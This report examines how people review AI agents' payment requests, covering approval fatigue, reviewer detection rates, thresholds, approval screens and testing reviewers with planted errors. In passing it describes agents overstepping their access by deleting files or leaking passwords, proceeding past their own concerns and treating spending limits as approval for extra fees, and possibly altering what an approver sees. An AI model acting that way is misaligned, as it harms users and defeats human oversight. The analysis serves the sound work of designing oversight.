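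British fraud figures are less encouraging. Losses to scams in which victims made the payment themselves rose by 39% to £583 million in 2021, the first full year after the largest banks introduced the check, according to the trade body UK Finance. Losses might have risen more without it, since the pandemic had moved much of life online. But fraudsters can also adapt by telling a victim to expect a mismatch, perhaps because the builder's "new account" is in his accountant's name, or by choosing a scam in which the victim knows the seller only by the name on the account, so the names match.

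The evidence is better on whether people obey warnings in web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, recorded what users did after more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about harmful and fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings that a connection might not be secure. So most people stop for some warnings, and design and context make a big difference. Ignoring a warning was not always a mistake, because many of the connection warnings appeared on harmless sites.

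A payment warning is less likely to stop a payment if a fraudster is on the phone explaining it away. Fiona Philipp confirmed both of her payments when Barclays rang her, because she believed the fraudsters. An agent's mistake may be easier to stop. If the agent misreads a digit in the account number and the bank reports that the name doesn't match, nobody is urging the homeowner to continue. The same warning would help less if she already believed a forged invoice, and it wouldn't help at all with the forgotten deposit, because the account does belong to the builder.

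The programming experiment supports this distinction between responding to a specific warning and finding an error without one. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed and a comment explained the problem, but they missed most of the errors that passed the check.

### Errors that reviewers do catch

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their real work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier experiments had no incentive to review the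 AI's recommendations properly. A homeowner with £12,000 at risk has a strong incentive to do so, while the accounts employee has expertise but less of a personal stake.

Research on human oversight relies heavily on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. Participants may care less than they would about their own money, but they may also be more suspicious, because an experiment about checking an AI gives them a reason to expect errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Greater suspicion may explain some of the improvement, but so may practice.

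Participants who approved each action also caught some of the assistant's mistakes in the experiment by He and colleagues. When asked to plan a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Only 6% of participants who let it run by itself got a correct result, compared with 23% of those who approved each action, so most approvers still got a wrong result. This is consistent with the currency task, because participants could see the wrong itinerary but not the missing trade.

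Reviewers can also spoil correct work. In a task about setting alarms, the assistant's initial plan was correct. It produced a correct result 95% of the time with no human involvement, but only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan. The equivalent measure for an approval gate is the false alarm rate, the share of correct payments that a reviewer stops. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is useful to the builder, because someone who rejected every payment would catch every wrong one.

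The Citigroup cases can't show how often bank staff catch mistakes, because they became famous for mistakes that staff missed. The Irish Times reports that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no full industry record to compare these numbers with. The numbers also exclude wrong entries that a checker sends back before the bank processes them.

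Complaints, lawsuits and newspaper stories about wrong payments don't show what share of them reviewers catch, because they involve only the payments reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers at one bank see 2,000 wrong payments in a year and stop 1,900, while reviewers at a second bank see 100 and stop none. The public could learn of 100 wrong payments at each bank, although the first bank's detection rate is 95% and the second's is zero.

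## How many approval requests a person can review properly

A reviewer who would catch an error in the first payment of the day may miss the same error in the eightieth. An accounts employee with three hours to review 80 payments, and no other work, has two and a quarter minutes for each. That is enough time to compare an invoice with a purchase order but not to call the supplier.

Approval fatigue makes this worse. Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong. An employee who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time and finishes earlier. On about two mornings in three, all 80 payments are fine, and releasing them unread would have had the same result. With each harmless request, the employee learns that reading makes no difference.

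### What software developers do with permission requests

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where coding agents ask before they run commands or change files. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

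This is close to a direct measurement of approval fatigue, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was about to make an automatic check the default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Many who reject a plan probably just want a different one, but they must have read it to know that. A company's reviewers might similarly look more carefully at one plan for the week's payments than at 400 separate requests.

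Many users stop answering requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still supervising but in a different way. Part of the increase in sessions without approvals may just be people changing a default setting they never liked. Interrupting also suits code better than payments, because a developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, while interrupting an agent after an instant transfer is too late.

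Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at what happens when supervision fails. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting a user's documents or leaking passwords. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request told the user too little to judge it. (Some reports involved both.)

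The second group matters for payments because paying more attention would not have helped reviewers much. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Similarly, a request to release "supplier batch 47, £38,200" doesn't show which payments are in the batch. Zhong and colleagues conclude that requests that are both frequent and uninformative push people towards always saying yes. Their collection includes only cases where something was wrong, so it can't show how often approval works.

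Reviewers of agents' finished code may be tiring too. The 400 reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more as they gained experience, and by the end they also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think this fits people working through a growing backlog with less attention. They did not measure whether the code improved, so some of the drop in comments may have been because the code needed fewer.

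All of this concerns software work. Someone who approves a £50,000 transfer may take more care than someone who approves a command, and a payment request is usually easier to understand. There is little public evidence on payment reviewers. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, assumes that an analyst typically takes six minutes per suspicious payment, because its designers had no public source for the real figure. They also had to assume how accurate the analysts are. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) observed only three professional fraud analysts reviewing transactions. Their speed varied widely, but their scores on the study's main performance measure did not differ significantly.

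### A thousand requests, five of them wrong

Suppose a company's agent sends a reviewer 1,000 payments a month and five are wrong. The reviewer stops 80% of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones. (These figures are invented.) That comes to four wrong payments and about 50 correct ones, so only about 7% of the stopped payments are wrong.

The reviewer has done well, but it won't feel that way, because thirteen times out of fourteen, stopping a payment led to a phone call, an apology and a supplier paid late. The careful reviewer is right 94.9% of the time, which is less often than a colleague who approves everything. A manager who praises people for a smooth queue will end up with reviewers who approve everything.

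If the detection rate fell to 30%, the reviewer would stop only one or two wrong payments a month. The false alarm rate would probably fall too, because a reviewer who isn't reading the requests has little reason to object to them. Suppliers would complain less, and the company might think its review process had improved.

At 30 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 8.3 hours. At three minutes each, they take 50 hours, more than a normal working week. Sorting out the 54 stopped payments adds nine hours if each takes ten minutes, which is more than the 1,000 reviews take at 30 seconds each.

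A recent experiment provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 requests from agents doing email, document and procurement tasks. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of these unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. With the best of four screens, they approved 24% and took 33 seconds. The table applies these results to the 1,000 payments.

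| Reviewer | Wrong payments stopped, out of 5 | Correct payments stopped, out of 995 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, three minutes each (invented) | 4.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tired, 30 seconds each, 1% false alarm rate (invented) | 1.5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 2.3 | 83 | 4.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 3.8 | 141 | 9.2 |

With the better screen, reviewers catch more errors but take twice as long and stop more correct payments. Hossain and colleagues' participants made only 12 decisions and saw an unsafe request half the time, so they had reason to be suspicious and no time to get bored. If only five payments in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers would probably stop a smaller share of both the wrong payments and the correct ones.

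### Reviewing only the largest payments

A threshold can greatly reduce the work because a few payments usually account for most of the money. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 payments average £200 and the other 20 average £50,000. The small payments total £196,000 and the large ones £1 million, so reviewing only the 20 large ones covers about 84% of the value.

Reviewing only the 20 large payments, at three minutes each, would take one hour. Glancing at all 1,000 payments for half a minute each would take about 8.3 hours. If the reviewer spent that time on the large payments instead, each could get 25 minutes, which is enough to open the contract and call the supplier.

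Reviewing only the payments above the threshold covers most of the money but misses most of the errors. If errors are equally common in large and small payments, 4.9 of the five wrong payments are below the threshold, and nobody reviews them. They cost about £980 a month on average. The company can reasonably accept this loss if the alternative is another 49 hours of review, though it may still want software to check the smaller payments for obvious mistakes.

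The £980 is an average, calculated as if errors happened independently. An agent that misreads one invoice may misread every invoice from that supplier. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests how AI agents spend money, the most common problems were duplicate payments and paying above the listed price, each of which occurred in 55 of the 175 failed runs. A threshold on single payments is a poor way to catch duplicates, because the second payment is no larger than the first.

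A company that stops reviewing small payments still needs cumulative limits. For example, software enforcing a cap of £20,000 per supplier per week would stop an agent from paying a £9,000 invoice a third time that week.

### When a payment is worth asking about

A threshold is a rough version of a more general rule. It is worth asking a person about a payment if

chance of error × unrecoverable loss × detection rate > cost of the review.

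Suppose a payment has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of errors, and none of the money could be recovered. Reviewing a £20,000 payment then saves £28 on average, and reviewing a £50 payment saves 7p. If each review takes three minutes of an employee's time at £20 an hour, it costs £1, so the company should ask for approval of the first payment but not the second. With these invented figures, a review breaks even when the potential loss is about £714.

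The cost of a review should include the cost of stopping correct payments. If this happens in 5% of reviews and each case costs £10 in phone calls and delays, it adds 50p to the cost of every review and raises the break-even loss to about £1,070. Only the unrecoverable part of a payment counts as a loss, so a payment that the company can easily reverse must be much larger to justify a review.

The chance of error is the hardest term to estimate. Agents made a money error in 119 of the 960 runs in *Agent Money Benchmark*, or about 12%, but some of its tasks contain deliberate traps, so the rate for ordinary bills should be much lower. Success rates on the adversarial tasks ranged from 7.7% for the weakest AI model to 100% for the strongest. A company that changes the model behind its agent should therefore reconsider its threshold, which may need to go up or down.

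The chance of error also varies between payments by the same agent. If it is 2% for a supplier the company has never paid, the break-even loss in the first calculation falls from £714 to £71. A £500 payment would then be worth reviewing only if the supplier were new.

The agent's own doubt is another useful sign. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of how web agents cope with online fraud, recorded 1,433 payment episodes in which an agent raised a concern, and the agent went ahead in 328 of them (23%). When the concern involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet, agents went ahead in only 3 of 360 cases. Deceived agents that had expressed a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees.

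The hard part of reviewing a payment is noticing that something is odd. Whenever an agent records a concern, software could send the payment to a person, whatever the sum, instead of letting the agent decide whether the concern matters. This would add some requests, but each would come with a specific reason to look. It wouldn't help with problems the agent didn't notice.

### How extra requests weaken the others

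The rule treats the detection rate as fixed, but the rate falls as the number of requests rises. Each request therefore takes up the reviewer's time and can also reduce the attention they give to other payments.

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 payments of £50,000 and catches 70% of errors. The company then adds 100 payments of £200 to the queue, and the reviewer now catches only 60% of errors across all payments. If each payment has a 0.2% chance of error and an error loses the full amount, reviewing the small payments saves £24 on average, but missing more errors in the large ones loses £200. The extra review time costs another £100, so the company is £276 worse off on average.

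*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue using 125 difficult actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reaches 20%. Asking the reviewer about every action lets 39% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 72% of actions lets 22% through. If the reviewer starts to tire after only ten reviews, the best policy is to ask about the riskiest 64%.

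The simulation involved no people, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It shows that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, but a real company can't use the 72% as a guide. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which the evidence on detection contradicts. The Claude Code test supports the basic assumption that reviewers get worse, though its testers began at 17%.

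A company could estimate its own curve by adding known errors to the queue and comparing how many the reviewer catches in the first and last hour. If the first 40 reviews of the day are much more accurate than the next 40, the company has a reason to consider a higher threshold or a second reviewer. For the homeowner, who gets perhaps one large request a year, the curve hardly matters unless her bank also asks her to approve every small purchase.

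### Where to put checks in a long task

An agent may take many steps before it proposes a payment, which raises the question of when to ask as well as how often. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, presents a mathematical model of this choice.

Researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants tended to look at the final result and, if it seemed wrong, check the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Checking only at the end wastes a lot of time when the mistake came early. But people also waste time if they check every step and there is no mistake, and one participant said she would "rather do it myself".

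The model looks for the schedule of checks that takes the least time on average. It needs the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time taken to check, diagnose and redo a step. For any possible next check, it adds up:

1. the time that the check takes;
2. the time for the remaining steps if everything so far is right, weighted by the chance of that;
3. for each place where the first error could be, the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task, weighted by the chance that the error is there.

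The calculation works backwards from the final step, which always has a check. At each step, it selects the next check that gives the lowest expected total. It adds more checks when the agent is unreliable or when redoing work after a mistake takes a long time.

In the main test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, made little difference when the error came in the middle, and took 4.5% longer when the error came late.

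The result suggests having an employee check the agent's work soon after it has read a set of invoices, before it matches them to orders and builds a payment list. If the agent has read the wrong column as the amount due, the employee can fix the problem once instead of finding it in 80 draft payments.

The model fits payments less well in other respects. It counts only time, so it treats an error that takes ten minutes to redo as being as bad as one that sends £50,000 to a stranger. Under the model, an accurate enough agent would need almost no checks along the way, and the last check before an instant transfer would carry no special weight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting money and other harms as well as time, and studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

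The model also assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is right. In the researchers' first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main test, six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so participants had little chance to learn that checking was pointless. An employee who sees one error in 200 payments does learn that.

Some participants wanted fewer checks for tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping basket, and were annoyed when the agent got them wrong. People who set their own approval thresholds may similarly require too few checks on payments that look routine.

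### Queues and deadlines

In a company, requests arrive whether or not anyone is free to read them. Suppose each review takes six minutes, so a reviewer can do 10 an hour, but 12 requests arrive every hour. After eight hours, 16 requests are waiting. The reviewer can stay late, leave them until tomorrow or speed up. Speeding up is the easiest, and suppliers won't complain because it doesn't delay their payments.

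Having more reviewers than the expected workload requires would help. The standard scenario in *PixSim* has six analysts for a stream of alerts that would keep about five of them busy. When the staff is halved, some alerts expire before anyone reads them. These results depend on the assumed review times and accuracy, but *PixSim* does account for reviewers' limited time, unlike a rule such as "a person approves every payment above £1,000".

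A company with too many requests can also change the order in which employees review them. If the accounts employee can properly review 30 of the 80 payments before lunch, they should start with those where a review is most useful, rather than those that arrived first. A £20,000 payment to a new supplier would come before a £50 phone bill. It is better to decide in advance what happens to the other 50 than to leave that decision to a tired employee just before lunch.

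Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between tasks, or between work done with and without an AI's help, to limit fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* also recommends rotating reviewers, but neither paper tests the idea. Rotation has a drawback in accounts departments, because someone who has dealt with a builder for three years is more likely to notice that his invoice looks wrong than someone new to the account. Keeping reviewers on the same supplier accounts but shortening their sessions might preserve some of that knowledge.

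Deadlines add to the pressure on reviewers. A fraudster who forges an invoice has good reason to mark it "final notice", since a reviewer in a hurry is less likely to ring the builder to check. Genuine urgency is also common, because suppliers do cut off late payers. An agent can reduce that urgency by asking early. If an invoice arrives on the 3rd and is due on the 30th, the agent can request approval on the 3rd instead of waiting until the 30th and giving the reviewer an hour.

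The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request before the deadline. If payments go through automatically, they will go out unreviewed on the busiest days, so a large transfer to a new account should usually wait. A regular electricity bill could go through, since the payee is known and the supplier will normally correct an overpayment.

### Payments too fast for anyone to review

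Some agents will make payments too quickly for a person to approve each one. Suppose an agent buys data from other companies' software at 1p per request and makes ten requests a second. That is 36,000 payments an hour, worth £360. A person who spent 30 seconds on each payment would need 300 hours to review one hour's payments.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. It warns that saturation can exist long before a failure reveals it. Saturation is worse when agents trade with each other, because one agent's payments can trigger more payments by the others.

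A person can still decide how much the agent may spend. With a cap of £50 a day, the agent in this example would have to stop after about eight minutes and 20 seconds, and an employee could then review what it had bought. This single request would be worth reading because it would arrive only when spending was unusual. The employee would assess the total and the pattern, which people can do, instead of reviewing 5,000 purchases one by one.

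Payments that are both large and urgent are harder to handle. A company treasury may have to move £2 million within seconds to keep a hedge in place. A person could not open an approval request in that time, and a cap low enough to make mistakes harmless would block the payment. The treasurer would have to make all the judgements in advance by writing a mandate, which for a hedge could include the market price at which the agent may act.

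## What a meaningful approval requires

Tapping "approve" is a check only if the person could have found out that the payment was wrong and stopped it. That depends on five conditions:

1. The approver sees the payee, the amount, the purpose and the consequence in plain terms.
2. The approver has information that does not come from the agent.
3. The approver has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.
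4. The approver can refuse without penalty.
5. The bank sends exactly the payment that the approver accepted.

If one of these is missing, the bank still gets a record of consent, but the payment may be no safer.

### Two screens for one invoice

Suppose the agent has prepared the builder's £12,000 transfer and the homeowner gets this request:

> Your agent wants to make a payment. Approve payment? Yes / No

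She can't tell whether the payment is for £12 or £12,000. To find out, she would have to ask the agent whose work she is supposed to be checking. A better request would appear in her bank's own app:

| What she sees | Where it comes from | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £12,000 now to Jones Roofing Ltd, account ending 4471 | The instruction her bank received | An agent whose summary differs from its instruction |
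| The name on this account is Jones Roofing Ltd | The receiving bank | A mistyped account number |
| You have paid this account once before: £2,000 on 14 January | Her bank's records | A changed account or a forgotten deposit |
| Final bill for the roof (open the invoice) | The builder's email | A misread sum |
| You will have £2,300 left, and your £1,450 mortgage payment is due on Friday | Her bank's records | A payment she can't afford yet |
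| This is an instant transfer, and we may not be able to get it back | The bank's rules for this type of payment | A reason to take more time |

Below this are four buttons: "Pay £12,000", "Not now", "Reject" and "Call the bank".

The line about January matters most here because the builder forgot to deduct the deposit. The bank doesn't know about the mistake, but it can remind her of the earlier payment just before she pays again. If the invoice were forged, the line would show that she had never paid this account and that her last payment to Jones Roofing went to a different one.

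The bank can use the UK's name-checking service for payees to get the account name without relying on the agent. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on* reports that claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of instant transfers since the service began, though its writer helped build the service and other changes may have contributed to the fall. *Confirmation of Payee*, a history by the payments operator Pay.UK, describes the service as a check on first-time payments, so the bank might have to show the earlier result for an account the approver has already paid.

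The invoice is harder to get independently, because her bank can't read her email and the agent would probably have to supply the file. She can avoid relying on the agent's copy by opening the builder's original message herself. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

### How much more information helps

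Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens, each on 20 of their volunteers. The unsafe requests are those that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
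| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In one example, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The consequence screen quoted that instruction, named the file and the recipient, and showed that the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows. The screen didn't flag the conflict with the instruction, so the reviewer had to work it out. Each statement linked to the recorded steps behind it, and the screen marked any evidence that was missing.

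Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated gain over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval of −3.8 to 19.7. The arrangement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

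For the builder's bill, a consequence line might read: "You asked your agent to pay what you still owe. This pays the full quoted price." Software would have to know both facts to write this line, and it can get them wrong. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitoring software behind the consequence screen flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could itself cause automation bias.

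### Forming a view before seeing the draft

People often lean towards an answer they have already seen, so one remedy is to make them give their own answer first. An accounts employee could type the amount due from the invoice before the agent's draft appears. If the employee types £10,000 and the agent has drafted £12,000, software can flag the difference.

Researchers call designs that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these designs reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. However, people tended to do better with the systems they liked and trusted less, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

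Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, but still gave the two almost equal weight in their final answer. The AI's estimate influenced them more when they were short of time. A company that asks employees to judge first therefore also needs to give them time to weigh the AI's answer against their own.

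*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An agent's statement that it verified the payee doesn't meet this condition, because the homeowner would have to verify the payee again to check it. A link that opens the invoice at the total does, since she can compare the total with the payment amount in seconds.

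A specific question may work better than a general warning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder, and asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. For a payment, a question about assumptions could be "This assumes you have paid no deposit. Is that right?" But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a bank that chose its approval screen by customer satisfaction might choose the wrong one.

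Approvers also need to understand the kind of payment they are checking. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially prone to over-rely on AI just outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. An employee who is good at checking builders' invoices may be much worse at checking a currency trade. People who only approve payments can lose the skill of preparing them, which is a reason to have employees make some payments by hand.

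### When to bring in a second person

A second approver who sees the same draft may make the same mistake as the first, as happened at Citigroup. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested another arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. In every dataset examined, this was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. The paper attributes the result to people being poor at telling good AI advice from bad.

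An accounts department could have a second employee review only the payments where the first employee and the agent disagree, for example about the amount or the account. That saves time, but a forged invoice could fool both the first employee and the agent, and then nobody else would check the payment. To guard against this, the company could require a second employee to check every large payment to a new account by phoning the supplier rather than rereading the invoice.

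### A real way to refuse

Someone who is unsure about a payment needs a third option besides "yes" and "no", such as "not now". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose not to answer 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with the advice chose not to answer 7% of the time. They were also readier to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. The homeowner has £12,000 at stake and may well reject a payment she thinks is wrong, but she may rarely notice when she doesn't know whether it is right. "Not now" lets her act on a slight doubt without having to decide that the builder's bill is wrong.

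Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca tested buttons like this in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023). They analysed 8,958 people in the UK who each dealt with three payments in a simulated banking app. One of the three was a scam, such as a false invoice for remodelling a kitchen. Compared with people using an app like those banks already had, people were 81% less likely to pay the scammer when the app warned them mainly about suspicious payments and offered clear buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank.

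Adding messages about the money people could lose cut successful scams by only 18%, and this effect had worn off by the third payment. The reduction from the buttons and targeted warnings grew to 94% when the scam was the third payment.

A bank shouldn't expect an 81% reduction in real fraud. The researchers had planted clues in the scams, a third of the payments were fraudulent, and in one version of the app the software always identified risky payments correctly. No fraudster was pressuring participants by phone to hurry. But the experiment is good evidence that a visible way to back out of a payment can prevent more fraud than additional warning text.

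Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written for the UK payments regulator, also favours fewer warnings, aimed at riskier payments. It adds that people who have reached the payment screen may already be committed to the purchase and want to finish quickly. An agent could ask for approval earlier, when the invoice arrives.

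Delays for unusual payments give people time to reconsider, but Akesson and colleagues tested postponement together with the other buttons, so their main result doesn't show how much it helps alone. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they would accept slight delays for secure payments, but few people would object to a "slight" delay in a survey. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that UK payment firms' stronger fraud controls seem to have added friction in some cases, mostly for riskier payments. It found no clear evidence that people use instant transfers less.

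Refusing a payment can also have consequences for the approver that don't appear on any screen, such as having to explain a late fee to a manager. The company can promise never to hold a reasonable refusal against anyone, and pay late fees from a central budget. It can also make refusing less work, for example by having the agent draft the query to the supplier.

### Approving the payment that the bank sends

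An approval is no longer meaningful if the payment details change afterwards. Dynamic linking already ties many UK and EU authentications to the amount and payee, but it doesn't cover everything the homeowner considered, such as which invoice she was paying. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the action as the system recorded it, not as the agent describes it, and checking again if any detail changes after the review.

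If a company approves 80 payments together, changing one account number should cancel the approval of that payment. Each approval should also cover only one attempt to pay. If the bank's system times out and the agent sends a £12,000 payment again, the second transfer needs its own approval unless the bank can confirm that the first one failed.

Approvals should also expire. Suppose the homeowner approves the builder's bill on Monday for payment on Friday, and on Wednesday the builder emails a corrected bill for £10,000. The bank would still send the £12,000 she approved, which is £2,000 too much.

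An agent that controls the browser on the approver's laptop might be able to change what she sees there or press the confirm button itself. If the request appears in the bank's app on her phone instead, the agent can't do either unless it also controls the phone. But she can't approve anything if the phone is lost or out of battery. A second device makes it more likely that a person approved the payment, but it doesn't help them spot a forged invoice.

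### How a firm can measure its gate

A firm can quickly install an approval gate and never learn whether anyone uses it to check payments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to document and test what a financial firm's agent may do. Its first author, Mike Hsu, used to head the US agency that supervises national banks.

One scheme classifies AI agents by how much they do alone. Under this scheme, to claim that people approve an agent's important actions, a firm needs records showing that they really review them. If people approve everything by reflex, the firm has to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings, and rely on other controls, such as spending caps.

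Hsu and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence. Approval time is the easiest to collect. An employee who releases a £12,000 payment in four seconds hasn't read the invoice, but one who takes 20 minutes may have been away from their desk. The edit rate is the share of drafts that reviewers correct, and the rejection rate is the share they refuse. Both can fall because reviewers have stopped reading or because the agent has improved. The firm should also record what the screen showed, since a reviewer can't be blamed for missing a changed account that never appeared on it.

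Measuring review quality by sampling takes more work. A second employee checks a random sample of approved payments against the original documents. If the employee finds no mistakes in 300 payments, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approved payments are wrong.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put harmless errors in their queue. The firm creates a draft payment with an error such as a duplicated invoice or a changed account number, and software blocks the payment even if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 such errors, their true detection rate is probably between 60% and 86%. If the firm relied on real errors instead, and there were five in every 1,000 payments, it would need about 8,000 payments to get 40 errors, and it might never discover the ones that reviewers missed.

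The test errors have to vary, because if they are all duplicate payments, reviewers will learn to look only for duplicates. They should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. When a test uses a false payee, sending the payment to an account the firm owns would protect the money if the block on test payments failed. Reviewers who know about the tests may check payments more carefully, which would help them catch real errors but make the measured detection rate less typical of a department without tests.

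A 99% approval rate reveals much less. Suppose three firms each review 1,000 payments and reject ten:

| Firm | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Good agent, careless reviewer | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Poor agent, careless reviewer | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

All three firms approve 99% of drafts. A careful reviewer checking the poor agent's drafts would reject about 50 and approve only 95%, so the firm with the lowest approval rate might have one of the best reviewers.

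A 99% approval rate is more worrying for some agents than for others. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, so a reviewer who approved nearly everything these agents did would usually have been right. In all nine cases that tested whether an agent would pay again for data it had already bought, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid and Claude Opus 5.5 declined. A firm that switched from Opus to Sonnet and still saw a 99% approval rate should look for duplicate payments.

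### Three people with the same £12,000 decision

The homeowner has full authority over her money, her bank can show her most of what she needs, and she can spare ten minutes for a payment this large. But she can't realistically have expert knowledge. She may be able to see that the roof is finished but not whether the builder laid it properly, and a surveyor would cost money. She approves only one large payment a year, too few to measure how well she judges them, so her bank would have to test the approval screen on many customers.

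More warnings could also leave her worse off if she ignores them. UK rules expect customers who claim a refund for a scam to have taken account of relevant warnings, so a bank that warns about everything might protect itself better than its customers. Frontier Economics reports that firms have rejected only 3% of eligible claims for lack of caution since October 2024, but one firm rejected more than a quarter.

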